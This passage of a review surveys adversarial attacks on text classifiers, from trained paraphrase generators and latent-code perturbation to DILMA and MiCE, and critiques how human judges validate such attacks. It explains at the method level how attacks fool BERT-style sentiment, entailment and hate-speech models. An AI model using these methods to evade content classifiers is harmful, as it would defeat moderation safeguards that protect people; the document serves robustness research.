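λ₁ is the share of the weight given to staying close to the original rather than fooling the victim, and λ₂ divides that share between exact wording and average meaning. With λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.5, exact wording and average meaning would each get 40% of the weight and fooling the victim would get 20%. Xu and colleagues tuned both weights to reach a chosen level of victim accuracy.

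A logarithm has no lower limit, so L_adv keeps rewarding the generator for reducing the probability of the true class long after the label has flipped. Cutting that probability from 10% to 1% lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 1% to 0.1%. Roth and colleagues' reward, by contrast, has an upper limit.

### From 12% to 68% label agreement

The first version of the generator succeeded in only one direction, from negative to positive. The classifier still labelled 99.8% of the rewritten positive reviews correctly, but only 28.4% of the negative ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that adding positive words to every review was the easiest strategy for the generator to learn. Those words leave positive reviews positive but make negative reviews look positive to the classifier, and probably to many readers.

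They then tried four changes:

- **Balancing.** In each batch, L_adv counts only the class that the generator is currently worst at attacking.
- **Label smoothing.** The generator aims for a moderate wrong prediction, such as 60% positive and 40% negative, instead of 100% positive. The loss is lowest at exactly that split, so the generator has no reason to push the sentiment any further.
- **Corrected embeddings.** The generator uses "counter-fitted" embeddings, the kind that push opposites such as "cheap" and "pricey" apart.
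- **Copying.** The generator rewrites only the words that matter most to the victim, judged by the victim's internal attention weights, and copies the rest.

Two annotators judged the sentiment of a small sample from each version. The first version is missing from their results.

| Generator | Victim's accuracy, positive reviews | Victim's accuracy, negative reviews | Original sentiment kept | Reversed | Cannot tell |
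|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99.8% | 28.4% | – | – | – |
| Balancing | 72.3% | 78.8% | 12% | 8% | 80% |
| Smoothing | 77.8% | 70.4% | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| Smoothing, corrected embeddings | 66.5% | 86.7% | 64% | 8% | 28% |
| Smoothing, corrected embeddings, copying | 70.9% | 83.8% | 68% | 2% | 30% |

Balancing removed the one-sidedness, but four in five reviews then had no clear sentiment. Smoothing made the largest difference to the annotators' agreement, and balancing added little once smoothing was used. In the final version, hardly any rewrites had the opposite sentiment, and most of the failures were reviews that the annotators could not classify.

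The final version reduced the victim's accuracy to 77.4%, so it fooled the victim on about 20% of the reviews. If 68% of those kept their sentiment, the validated success rate is roughly 14%. That is more than four times the victim's error rate on ordinary reviews, with one rewrite per review. Xu and colleagues could have tuned the generator to succeed more often, but the rewrites would have been of somewhat lower quality.

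The version with the copying step preserved labels best, but it had largely stopped paraphrasing and was close to token modification. In one negative review, it changed only "avoid when looking into a home" to "canceling when looking into a home". In a positive one, "these guys were all awesome" became "these guys were all impresses". A reader can still tell the sentiment, but both rewrites are unnatural and keep the original sentence structure.

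### Comparison with other attacks at the same victim accuracy

An attack can always succeed more often by producing worse text, so Xu and colleagues tuned each method until the victim classifier's accuracy was about the same under all of them, then compared the texts. The table shows results at the middle of their three accuracy levels. HotFlip here replaces whole words, as does TYC, another white-box attack. Higher scores are better for overlap, similarity and fluency.

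| Attack | Victim's accuracy | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning | Fluency | BERT's accuracy | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TYC | 75.3% | 41.2 | −7.6 | −20.7 | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 | −7.8 | 91.7% | 0.3 |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 | −2.9 | 92.8% | 1 |
| Trained generator | 77.1% | 83.5 | 74.6 | −5.6 | 92.6% | 0.03 |

TextFooler fooled the victim slightly more often than the generator did and still scored better on all three measures of quality. The generator was more than 30 times as fast, not counting its training. Against a second victim, a convolutional network, TextFooler could not reduce accuracy below 87.7%, while the generator reduced it to 69.1%.

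Crowdworkers then rated 50 successful examples from each of the three best methods at two accuracy levels. They found TextFooler's texts the most natural and the closest to the originals, but rated the generator best at keeping the original sentiment. HotFlip was the weakest overall.

The BERT column gives the results of testing a separate classifier, 97.0% accurate on the original reviews, on texts written to fool the recurrent network. BERT disagreed with the original label on 7.4% of the generator's rewrites, compared with 22.9% for the recurrent network. If BERT recognises real changes of sentiment, at most about a third of the recurrent network's apparent errors were such changes. (This estimate is not from the paper.) Most of the errors were specific to the recurrent network, so an attacker who trained the generator on a classifier other than the target would gain little.

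### Retraining the classifiers

Xu and colleagues also trained a second copy of the victim classifier alongside the generator, using both the original texts and the generator's latest rewrites, all with the original labels. For comparison, they retrained two more copies in the usual way, one on a fixed set of HotFlip examples and the other on a fixed set from TextFooler, and then attacked all of them. The generator in this experiment lacked the copying step because that step had made it less useful for defence.

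| Classifier | Accuracy with no attack | Under TYC | Under HotFlip | Under TextFooler | Under the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original victim | 96.8% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| Retrained on HotFlip | 96.6% | 69.5% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 83.2% |
| Retrained on TextFooler | 96.9% | 73.1% | 80.1% | 74.5% | 86.3% |
| Trained with the generator | 97.2% | 76.0% | 97.1% | 76.5% | 90.0% |

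Retraining on HotFlip's examples made the classifier more vulnerable to all three word-replacement attacks, including HotFlip itself. Xu and colleagues suspect the examples were so poor that they mostly added noise. In one review, for example, HotFlip had replaced "hard" with "ginko".

The copy that trained with the generator did best against every attack, but its gains were uneven. HotFlip now hardly affected it, and the generator lost most of its effectiveness against it. Its accuracy rose by only 2.9 points against TextFooler and 0.7 against TYC. As with SCPN and Ribeiro and colleagues' rules, the clearest gains were against familiar kinds of edit.

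### Moving a sentence's code

Another way to avoid the jump between words is to change a code, a list of numbers that represents the whole sentence, instead of changing the words directly. A decoder then turns the changed code back into text.

Zhao and colleagues used no gradients from the victim classifier. Their generator writes a sentence from a code of 100 numbers, and they trained a separate network to find the code of a given sentence. They then drew 100 random codes very close to that one and decoded them all. If none of the resulting sentences changed the classifier's prediction, they widened the range by 0.01 and drew again. They kept the closest code that changed the prediction. A variant that starts with a wide range and narrows it was about four times as fast.

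Nearby codes do not always give similar sentences. In one example from the textual entailment task, the first sentence described a man in blue jean shorts grilling, and the second was "the man is walking his dog". The attack changed the second sentence to "a man is winning a race", which moved the most accurate classifier's prediction from contradiction to neutral. The true label may well still be contradiction, since a man at a grill is not winning a race, but the new sentence is unrelated to the original. In a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs, people judged 81% of the rewrites similar to the original when the attack targeted a simple recurrent network, and 58% when it targeted the most accurate classifier. Grammaticality fell less, from 86% to 78%. Participants were not asked whether the true label had changed.

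Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Sentence Generation with Gradient-based Perturbation*, did use the gradient. Their victim was a recurrent network that encoded a Yelp review as a code z and predicted its sentiment from z, with 86% accuracy on test reviews. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the review from the same code. The attack is a single step,

z′ = z − ε sign(∇L),

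where L is the victim's loss for the opposite sentiment. Each number in the code moves by ε in whichever direction makes the opposite sentiment more likely, and the decoder writes out the result. A larger ε fools the victim more often.

The sentences read better than those of an older word-replacement attack, and raters preferred them 63% to 37%. But when people judged the sentiment of 600 samples, they chose the original label only 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. This contradicts Hsieh and colleagues' claim that the sentiment stayed the same for human judges. In one example, a review that called a tyre shop's staff friendly, knowledgeable and helpful became one that called them "not knowledgeable".

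The design makes this outcome likely because the victim has learned which changes to the code distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, and the decoder has learned to write text that matches the code. When the attack moves the code towards "negative", the decoder tends to write a negative review.

Hsieh and colleagues also sent the same samples to Amazon's commercial sentiment classifier, whose accuracy fell from 77% on the original reviews to 61%. They count this as a successful black-box attack. But the classifier gave the original label more often than people did, so much of the 16-point drop may come from reviews whose sentiment had changed and which the classifier labeled correctly.

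*AdvCodec* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) avoided part of the problem by adding to the original text instead of rewriting it. The attack optimised the code of an extra sentence, or of extra words scattered through the text, and decoded it with a network that follows a grammatical tree. This cut the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 70.3% to 0.6%.

### Writing adversarial reviews from scratch

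A generator can write adversarial examples without starting from an original text. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained a conditional variational autoencoder to write new film reviews that a person would call negative but a classifier would call positive, or the reverse. The encoder turns a training review into a code, and the training loss keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. The decoder takes a code and a class and writes a review. After training, the attacker can draw a random code from that distribution, choose a class, and get a new review in about 0.014 seconds without querying the classifier.

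Ren and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, using the Gumbel-softmax to pass the network's gradients back to the decoder. They also added one discriminator for each class, a small network that learns to distinguish real reviews of that class from generated ones. They trained the generator on two sets of film reviews to produce texts that the discriminators would classify as real and the convolutional network would misclassify. They then judged the validity of 100 texts for each setting by hand.

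| Data | Discriminators | Nominal success | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Short reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | No | 94.1% | 15% |
| Long reviews (IMDB) | Yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| Long reviews (IMDB) | No | 94.3% | 12% |

The discriminators have little effect on nominal success, but validity depends almost entirely on them. Ren and colleagues explain that without discriminators, the easiest way to make the classifier label a "positive" review negative is to add words like "bad", which make the review actually negative. A discriminator trained on real positive reviews can penalise such words because they seldom appear in those reviews.

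Before training against the victim classifier, the same generator fooled it with 10.3% of its short reviews and 20.1% of its long ones. Some of these were probably ordinary classifier errors, and others were probably reviews generated with the wrong sentiment. The results after training suggest a validated success rate of about 70%, far above the estimates given so far for the trained rewriters.

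The task is easier, however, because the generator doesn't have to attack a particular text or preserve any meaning beyond the sentiment. It can therefore keep producing the kinds of review that this victim classifier misclassifies. Ren and colleagues checked for repetition and found that more than 70% of a million generated texts were unique. But their definition of unique is generous, since a text can share nearly 80% of its four-word sequences with another and still count. They also describe the validity check only as a manual evaluation and do not say whether independent annotators carried it out.

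The same generator can rewrite a given review if the encoder supplies the code. This way, it fooled the victim on 87.1% of short reviews and 92.8% of long ones, slightly more than TextBugger, an attack that uses misspellings and synonyms (85.1% and 90.5%). Ren and colleagues don't report how many of the rewrites human judges found valid. One example they call fluent and sensible changes "read the novel" to "love the book", which adds a sentiment.

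### Adjusting a language model for each text

A masked language model predicts hidden or existing words from their context, and sampling from it gives a slightly altered sentence. *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2021) trained such a model and then adjusted it separately for each text it attacked. The group's earlier paper, *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (2020), tried the approach on bank transactions and health records as well as text.

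Their method, DILMA, assumes that the attacker cannot see inside the victim, a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The gradients come from a substitute, a smaller recurrent network trained on half of the data. In each round, the language model proposes a sentence through the straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The program then computes

β(1 − d)² − log(1 − p),

where p is the substitute's probability for the true class and d is the estimated number of changed words, and adjusts the last layers of the language model to lower it. Counting changed words is not a smooth operation, so a further network, trained on about two million sentence pairs, estimates d. From all the sentences proposed, the attack keeps the one with the fewest changes among those that fool the substitute. The next text starts again from the original language model, so DILMA is really a search that happens to use training as its search method.

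On short phrases from film reviews, DILMA lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 94% to 57%, or to 53% with the distance term. Sampling from the unadjusted language model lowered it to 72%, and PWWS, a synonym-replacement attack, to 78%. (Elsewhere the paper gives RoBERTa's starting accuracy as 82%, which would make all these drops smaller.)

The examples cast doubt on many of the successes, because the generated text often means something different from the original. "Flat, misguided comedy" became "witty and misguide good comedy", and "a rehash of every gangster movie" became "a rehash of every good film". When the task was to recognise what a user wants, "i wanna play the movie" became "i wanna play the games". The distance term can't prevent this because it measures only how many words change.

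Crowdworkers judged 200 of the film phrases after each of five attacks, and for every attack their labels matched the original about 70% of the time. This result is hard to interpret because Fursov and colleagues give no figure for the unaltered phrases. Some of the disagreement probably comes from phrases whose sentiment was never clear, since people agreed with the original label on just 72% of HotFlip's phrases, even though HotFlip had reduced RoBERTa's accuracy by only two points. Still, people disagreed with the original label on 30% of DILMA's phrases and RoBERTa disagreed on 43%, so changes in the phrases' sentiment could explain a large part of RoBERTa's apparent errors.

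The DILMA paper presents resistance to retraining as the attack's main advantage. It scores a successful rewrite as 1 divided by the number of changed words, and a failure as 0. After RoBERTa was retrained on 5,000 of each attack's examples, DILMA's score on film phrases fell from 0.190 to 0.154, while that of PWWS fell from 0.156 to 0.068. But the unadjusted language model, which doesn't target the classifier, was the most resistant, falling only from 0.137 to 0.126. Rewrites that change a phrase's true label would produce this pattern, because retraining shouldn't teach a good classifier to call a rewrite negative when it really is positive.

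### Flipping the prediction when the label may change

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built a very similar system to explain a classifier's decision by finding a small edit that changes it. They contrast this with an adversarial attack, which has to cause an error. Their edits can change the text's true label, and often should.

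The editor is a T5 encoder-decoder. During training, the program uses the classifier's gradients to find the words that matter most to its prediction. It hides those words and trains T5 to fill the gaps from the surrounding text and the label. To edit a new text, it hides the important words again and gives T5 the opposite label. It searches for the smallest share of words it can hide while still changing the prediction, trying up to 60 candidates in the first round and up to 180 in each of the next two.

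| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Predictions flipped | Words changed | Fluency (1 = same as original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment | 95.9% | 100% | 17.3% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup topic | 85.3% | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.97 |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 84% | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.98 |

The fluency score is the ratio of a language model's loss on the edited text to its loss on the original, so a value near 1 means the edited text is about as predictable as the original. For 76 of the film reviews, Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE with people who had edited the same reviews to reverse their sentiment. The people changed 14.9% of the words, and MiCE changed 17.9%. Even a T5 without the special training flipped the classifier's prediction on 99.5% of the film reviews, but it changed 36% of the words.

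MiCE's encoder-decoder can therefore flip a 96% accurate classifier every time, in text that scores as fluent, if the true label is free to change. This is strong evidence that natural adversarial examples are hard to produce because they must preserve the label. The evidence would be stronger if the same editor had been run with and without that requirement, and if people had rated the fluency. MiCE also had the advantage of hundreds of tries per text and reviews of about 230 tokens, while Roth and colleagues' generator had 48 tries and much shorter texts.

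A few of MiCE's edits are adversarial examples by accident. One review praised a film's characters, acting and comic moments and ended with a score of 7/10. When MiCE changed the score to 4/10, the classifier labelled the review negative, although nearly every sentence was still praise. Ross and colleagues found that, in 902 reviews whose label MiCE had flipped by changing at most 5% of the words, ratings were among the items it edited most disproportionately. But to turn reviews negative, MiCE also tended to use words such as "awful", "disappointed" and "annoying", which would change a human reader's judgement of the review too.

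## Studies in which people judge the rewritten texts

When an altered text changes a classifier's prediction, a person has to judge whether the new prediction is wrong. Several groups have therefore shown altered texts to readers, with very different results. For the TextFooler attack, estimates of the share of acceptable texts range from 4% to 86%. Much of this range comes from differences in what the researchers asked, how they displayed the texts and how they counted the votes.

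### What to ask

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, put three questions to crowdworkers. (The same group later trained the generator for Yelp reviews.)

1. Does the altered text paraphrase the original well? (Workers could answer yes, somewhat or no.)
2. Does it sound natural? (There were three grades, from "very unnatural" up to "natural".)
3. Is it positive or negative? (Workers could also choose "cannot tell".)

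People can judge the same rewritten text good in one respect and bad in another. Misspelling "bubble" as "bybble" makes a film review less natural but doesn't change its meaning or sentiment. Turning a positive review of a knife into a positive review of a phone case changes only the meaning. The sentence saying that a company "has succeeded in cutting" jobs is natural English, but an investor may label it differently from the original.

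The third question tests label preservation, and a natural adversarial example must also pass the second. Xu and colleagues showed workers the original only with the first question. This is sensible, because a reader who sees both texts may carry the sentiment of one over to the other. Roth and colleagues instead had their judges compare each rewrite with its original and mark whether the two had the same sentiment.

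Xu and colleagues tested six attacks on sentiment classifiers and had people judge the three best: TYC, HotFlip and TextFooler. For each attack, at each of two strengths, workers saw 25 texts that had gone from positive to negative and 25 that had gone the other way. To screen out careless workers, the researchers mixed in questions they had answered themselves and dropped anyone who got fewer than 80% right. They conclude that all three attacks trade some of the original sentiment for success, and in a way "cheat" by reversing it. HotFlip and TextFooler did this least. But they also report that, for these two, workers' judgments agreed with the original sentiment more often as the attack got stronger, which is the opposite of a trade-off. With only 50 texts per setting, some of this could be chance.

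### Display, answer options and votes

In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, judges rated each altered text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (half a point) or dissimilar (0). The average score was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for entailment, which suggests that TextFooler hardly changes the meaning.

Crowdworkers in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) judged the same attack much more harshly. They saw two short fragments, one above the other, with the changed word highlighted, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the change preserved the meaning. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.5, below the neutral point of 4, and only 24% scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). Hauser and colleagues think the gap comes from how the texts were displayed, because people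 who compare two long documents that differ in a few words will tend to call them similar without studying those words.

From these ratings they estimated how many attacks are valid, counting an attack as valid only if every change passed. If a share q of changes pass, and the changes are independent, a text with k changes passes with probability qᵏ. With q at 24%, a text with two changes passes about 6% of the time, and one with three changes 1.4%. Averaged over the number of words each attack changed, the estimates were about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues argue that even these estimates are too high, but requiring every change to pass is far too strict for a sentiment classifier, since many changes of meaning don't change the sentiment.

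The share of rewrites judged valid also depends on the answer options and on how researchers count "cannot tell". For the final version of the Yelp generator, annotators judged that 68% of reviews kept their sentiment and 2% reversed it, and they answered "cannot tell" for the other 30%. If "cannot tell" counts as a failure, 68% of the rewrites are valid. If the researchers leave those reviews out, 97% are. If they had forced a choice and the annotators had split evenly on the unclear reviews, the figure would have been 83%. A study that offers only "positive" and "negative" therefore overstates how often an attack that produces garbled text preserves the sentiment.

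The results also depend on how the judges' votes are combined. If each of three judges independently has a 10% chance of calling a harmless comment toxic, a majority will call it toxic about 3% of the time, but at least one judge will do so about 27% of the time. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) used the majority vote of five judges for the label and averaged their ratings of how likely a person was to have written the text. Its judges did about equally well on original and altered texts.

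Researchers usually report how far the judges agreed as Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the share of pairs of judges who agree and C is the share that would agree by chance. With two equally common labels C is 50%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs agree. Low agreement can mean careless judges, but it can also mean that the text has no clear label. In that case the classifier's answer is not clearly an error.

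### What 378 readers noticed

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, reviewed fifteen earlier attack papers. Three used no human judges, and eight used between two and six (TextFooler used two). Their own survey had 378 participants and covered nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers built on DistilBERT, a 2019 model. Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, never both versions of the same text. For each text, they labelled its sentiment and said whether they thought a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

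| Texts | Given the original label | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

The first row is what most other studies lack. Readers disagreed with the official label on 11% of texts that nobody had touched, so the 28% disagreement on altered texts overstates the damage. Suppose readers match the official label on 88.8% of texts whose sentiment is unchanged and on 11.2% of texts whose sentiment has reversed. The share v of altered texts that kept their sentiment then solves

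0.888v + 0.112(1 − v) = 0.719,

which gives 78%. (This correction is not in the paper, and it ignores texts whose sentiment has become unclear.)

BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack take their substitutes from a language model, while TextFooler and IGA take theirs from word embeddings. Readers found BAE's texts less suspicious than TextFooler's, but gave them the original label only slightly more often than chance. Hauser and colleagues explain that this happens because a word can fit the context perfectly without preserving the meaning. For example, "great" and "awful" both fit in "The food was ___". Any generator that relies on a language model to produce good English could change the meaning in the same way.

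If suspicion and label were independent, 29% of the altered texts would get the original label and not be suspected, compared with 70% of the unaltered ones. The true figure for altered texts is probably a little higher, because a clear text is likely to meet both conditions. Readers suspected 87% of the altered texts they found least clear and 26% of those they found clearest.

Two features of the survey probably made participants more suspicious. The introduction told them that a program had replaced words in some of the texts, so they were looking for alterations. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose texts evenly across levels of alteration, up to 40% of the words, rather than in the proportions the attacks usually produce. Suspicion rose with the number of altered words, but whether a text kept its original label did not depend on that number.

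The paper also reports that grammar errors do not make readers suspicious, but it may have reversed the answers to its questionnaire, which asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar. Readers suspected 45% of the texts in the "yes" column and 73% of those in the "no" column, and the paper takes "yes" to mean that the text had errors. If "yes" means that the text followed the rules, as the question's wording suggests, bad grammar does raise suspicion. This reading would also explain why readers seemed to find fewer errors as attacks changed more words, while a grammar checker found more.

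### Nine in ten discarded, but mostly before anyone read them

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, wanted a test set for language models with reliable labels. They ran a range of attacks on five standard tasks, including film sentiment and entailment, and filtered the results. Their summary is that around 90% of adversarial examples either change the meaning or mislead human annotators too. Other papers could easily quote this as a finding about human judgement, but the breakdown tells a different story. For film sentiment, it looks like this:

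| Outcome, as a share of successful attacks | TextFooler | TextBugger | Average of five word-level attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded: did not fool the other two classifiers | 63.6% | 64.9% | 61.5% |
| Discarded: more than 15% of words changed | 11.1% | 22.4% | 16.0% |
| Discarded: fewer than four of five judges agreed | 10.6% | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| Discarded: judges agreed on a different label | 5.4% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
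| Kept | 9.4% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Kept, as a share of texts that reached the judges | 37% | 78% | 47% |

The last row is calculated from the others. The first filter removed most of the texts, and it didn't depend on human judgment. A text that fools one classifier but not two others can still be a good adversarial example. Of the texts that people saw, just under half were kept for the film sentences, and between 29% and 42% for the other four tasks.

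Even these shares do not apply to the attacks as a whole, because the judges saw only texts that passed the filters. If a rewrite really has changed the sentiment, all three classifiers are likely to detect the change, so the rewrite is likely to pass the first filter. The limit on changed words has the opposite effect and tends to exclude such rewrites.

TextBugger relies on typing errors, and its texts kept their label about twice as often as TextFooler's. Readers easily understand an error like "bybble", though it doesn't look natural. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept such texts in the test set because the judges agreed on what they meant.

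They applied the same procedure to the encoder-decoder paraphraser SCPN. Its success rate fell from 65.4% to 6.9% on film sentiment and from 87.7% to 6.8% on entailment. The paper does not break down these drops by step, so the share of rewrites that people rejected is unknown.

The judges were better prepared than most, since they had to get 85% right on 20 practice examples before they could start. The qualified workers had a kappa of 0.74 on ordinary film sentences, but an average of only 0.26 on the altered sentences before filtering. If the two labels were equally common, the share of pairs agreeing would have dropped from 87% to 63%. The four-out-of-five rule would also throw out some unaltered sentences. A qualified worker was right about 89% of ordinary film sentences, so if their mistakes were independent, the rule would reject 9% of them.

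With this, TextFooler has had four rather different tests:

| Study | What judges decided | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| *Is BERT Really Robust?* | Whether the whole text is similar to the original | 0.91 out of 1 (film reviews) |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Sentiment of the altered text alone | 86% match the original label |
| Wang and colleagues | Sentiment, with at least four of five judges agreeing | 37% match, among texts that passed the automatic filters |
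| Hauser and colleagues | Whether one highlighted change keeps the meaning | 24% of changes pass, an estimated 4% of whole texts |

The studies also used different texts and victim classifiers, so the differences between their questions cannot explain all the variation in their results. Still, a figure for "valid" adversarial examples means little unless the reader knows what the judges were asked.

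### A generator built for naturalness

Word-level attacks start from human writing and damage it. Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022), in *NaturalAdversaries*, tried the opposite: let a language model write a new text around a few chosen words, then have people say how natural it is. Their generator was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, which simply continues a prompt from left to right. The method has five steps:

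1. **Attribution.** A program scores how much each word of an existing text contributed to the victim's decision.
2. **Selection.** The program keeps the fifth of the words with the highest scores.
3. **Training.** GPT-2 learns to write a text when given its key words and its label. The training texts are ones that the victim labelled correctly.
4. **Generation.** GPT-2 gets the key words of a text together with the opposite label, and writes something new.
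5. **Judgement.** Three crowdworkers decide what the true label of the new text is and whether it reads naturally.

Step 1 has two versions. The black-box version uses LIME, which hides random words, records how the victim's prediction changes across 2,000 variants, and fits a simple linear formula with a weight for each word. The white-box version uses integrated gradients, which starts from a blank input, moves in small steps towards the real text, and adds up how strongly each word affects the prediction along the way.

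The attack happens in step 4. The key words of a hateful comment are those that push the classifier towards labelling it hateful. A harmless text that contains them should mislead the classifier, as should a hateful text built from harmless-looking words. GPT-2's output may not match the requested label, so crowdworkers have to supply the true one. There is no original text whose label must be preserved, so a text counts as a success if the classifier's label differs from theirs.

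Gabriel and colleagues attacked a hate-speech classifier based on RoBERTa (2019) and an entailment classifier based on DeBERTa (2020). For entailment, GPT-2 wrote only the second sentence of each pair. The source texts came from DynaHate and ANLI, which people had written to fool classifiers. Workers judged 150 texts from each method. The last column below gives the attacked classifier's F1 score on a separate, difficult test after further training on those 150 texts. Before that training, the score was 55.01 for hate speech and 76.95 for entailment.

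| Task and method | Judged natural | Fooled the victim | Fooled a second classifier | F1 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, TextFooler | 53% | 69% | 59% | 55.59 |
| Hate speech, HotFlip | 27% | 30% | 55% | 55.92 |
| Hate speech, GPT-2 with LIME | 67% | 30% | 55% | 55.90 |
| Hate speech, GPT-2 with gradients | 73% | 21% | 36% | 56.69 |
| Entailment, TextFooler | 57% | 57% | 46% | 76.82 |
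| Entailment, HotFlip | 64% | 33% | 38% | 76.98 |
| Entailment, GPT-2 with LIME | 73% | 31% | 43% | 76.98 |
| Entailment, GPT-2 with gradients | 89% | 27% | 42% | 76.97 |

On entailment, the more natural a method's texts were, the less often they fooled the victim. Four methods would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. With 150 texts per method, the gap between 33% and 27% is about what chance would produce, so the pattern depends mainly on TextFooler, which stands apart from the other methods. On hate speech there is no such pattern. HotFlip's texts were by far the least natural but fooled the victim no more often than those of GPT-2 with LIME.

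An attacker wants texts that are natural and also fool the classifier. The paper doesn't report how many texts did both, but if the two were independent, multiplying their rates would put TextFooler ahead on both tasks, with 37% of its hate-speech texts and 32% of its entailment texts, compared with at most 24% for either GPT-2 version. The comparison is not quite fair to GPT-2, because TextFooler keeps querying the classifier until it finds a weakness, while GPT-2 writes its text without checking.

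It would be more useful to compare a generator without feedback with the texts in DynaHate and ANLI. People wrote these texts to be hard to classify, so success rates of 21% to 31% may be no higher than the victim classifiers' normal error rates on such texts. Gabriel and colleagues don't give those error rates.

The voting rule also affects the hate-speech results. A text counted as toxic if even one of the three workers thought so, and kappa was only 0.51. In one published success, the speaker is glad a vaccine is popular but wonders whether it "would be a good thing for our democracy". The post's official label is toxic, but the classifier labelled it non-toxic, and many readers would agree with the classifier. An entailment example is much more convincing. The premise is that the band Kobo Town is based in Toronto, Ontario. GPT-2 wrote "Kobo Town is based in Canada", and the classifier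 did not label this as following from the premise.

Retraining on the gradient version's texts raised the hate-speech score by 1.68 points, compared with 0.58 for TextFooler's texts. Neither set changed the entailment score. The hate-speech gain is interesting for so few texts, but Gabriel and colleagues did not try retraining on 150 ordinary labelled comments, which might have helped as much.

### The validated success rate

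Multiplying an attack's nominal success rate by the share of successes that judges accept gives a success rate that accounts for their judgments. The first row below is for film sentiment, and the other three are for financial news.

| Attack | Nominal success | Label kept | Validated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 32% |
| Untrained paraphraser | 13.2% | 100% | 13% |
| Paraphraser trained by reinforcement learning | 79.9% | 59% | 47% |
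| Most thorough token-modification search | 91.2% | 50% | 46% |

The search beats the trained paraphraser by 11 points on nominal success, and after validation the two are level.

These products are imprecise because they rest on small samples. For SCPN, workers labelled 100 successful paraphrases, so sampling error alone puts the validated rate between 29% and 36%. Roth and colleagues used 41 financial texts, which gives a range of 32% to 59% for the search. They would have needed about 480 independent rewrites from each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 59% and 50% label preservation.

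There is a further problem when an attack produces many candidates. The trained paraphraser often has many successes among its 48 rewrites of a text. Roth and colleagues grouped the successful rewrites by similarity and showed the judges a selection, usually between 6 and 12 per text. The 59% therefore describes rewrites, whereas the 79.9% describes original texts. If a text has m successful rewrites and each keeps the label with probability v, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

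1 − (1 − v)ᵐ.

With v at 59%, this probability is 59% for one rewrite, 83% for two and over 99% for six. Nearly every nominal success would then include a valid adversarial example, and the validated rate would be close to 80%. If instead the rewrites of a text either all kept the label or all lost it, the rate would stay at 47%. The generator tends to put the same stock phrase into every version, which suggests that the true rate is nearer 47% than 80%, but nobody has measured it.

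The relevant figure depends on how the attacker chooses a candidate. Someone who reads the candidates and picks a good one benefits from the whole set, so a careful human attacker might do better with the trained paraphraser than the figure in the table. A program that sends out a successful candidate at random can expect about 47%. The search returns only one rewrite, so its 46% applies in both cases.

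The choice of texts probably made both methods look better than they are. The untrained paraphraser had also succeeded in 18 of the 41 cases (44%). Its best success rate across the whole test set was 21.4%, so such easy texts can make up at most about 27% of the trained model's successes. If easy texts also keep their label more often, the true shares are lower than 59% and 50%.

The judges had also co-written the paper, and only one was a native English speaker. Judging blind guards against open favouritism, but people who have worked with a generator for months may recognise phrases it often produces. The labels in the financial data were not very reliable either, because the paper used the version in which only half of the original annotators had to agree.

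### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Papers increasingly use language models as judges alongside people. *Q-FAKER* (2025) describes an attack that generates texts with a language model and never queries the victim model. Four people judged whether each text was toxic or sensitive, how well it kept the original's meaning, and whether it seemed written by a person without any manipulation. The paper reports that the attack preserves meaning and makes texts more natural. It also includes ratings by ChatGPT, citing doubts about the fairness of human annotators.

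In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) returned to word substitution, this time assuming an attacker who sees only the victim model's label and can make only a few queries. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts from each of two film-review collections. Their labels matched the original sentiment for 70.4% of the short reviews (20 words on average) and 90.6% of the long ones (215 words on average). The attack had fooled BERT, a 2018 model, on 94% of short reviews and 89% of long ones. Multiplying by the volunteers' rates gives validated success rates of roughly 66% and 80%.

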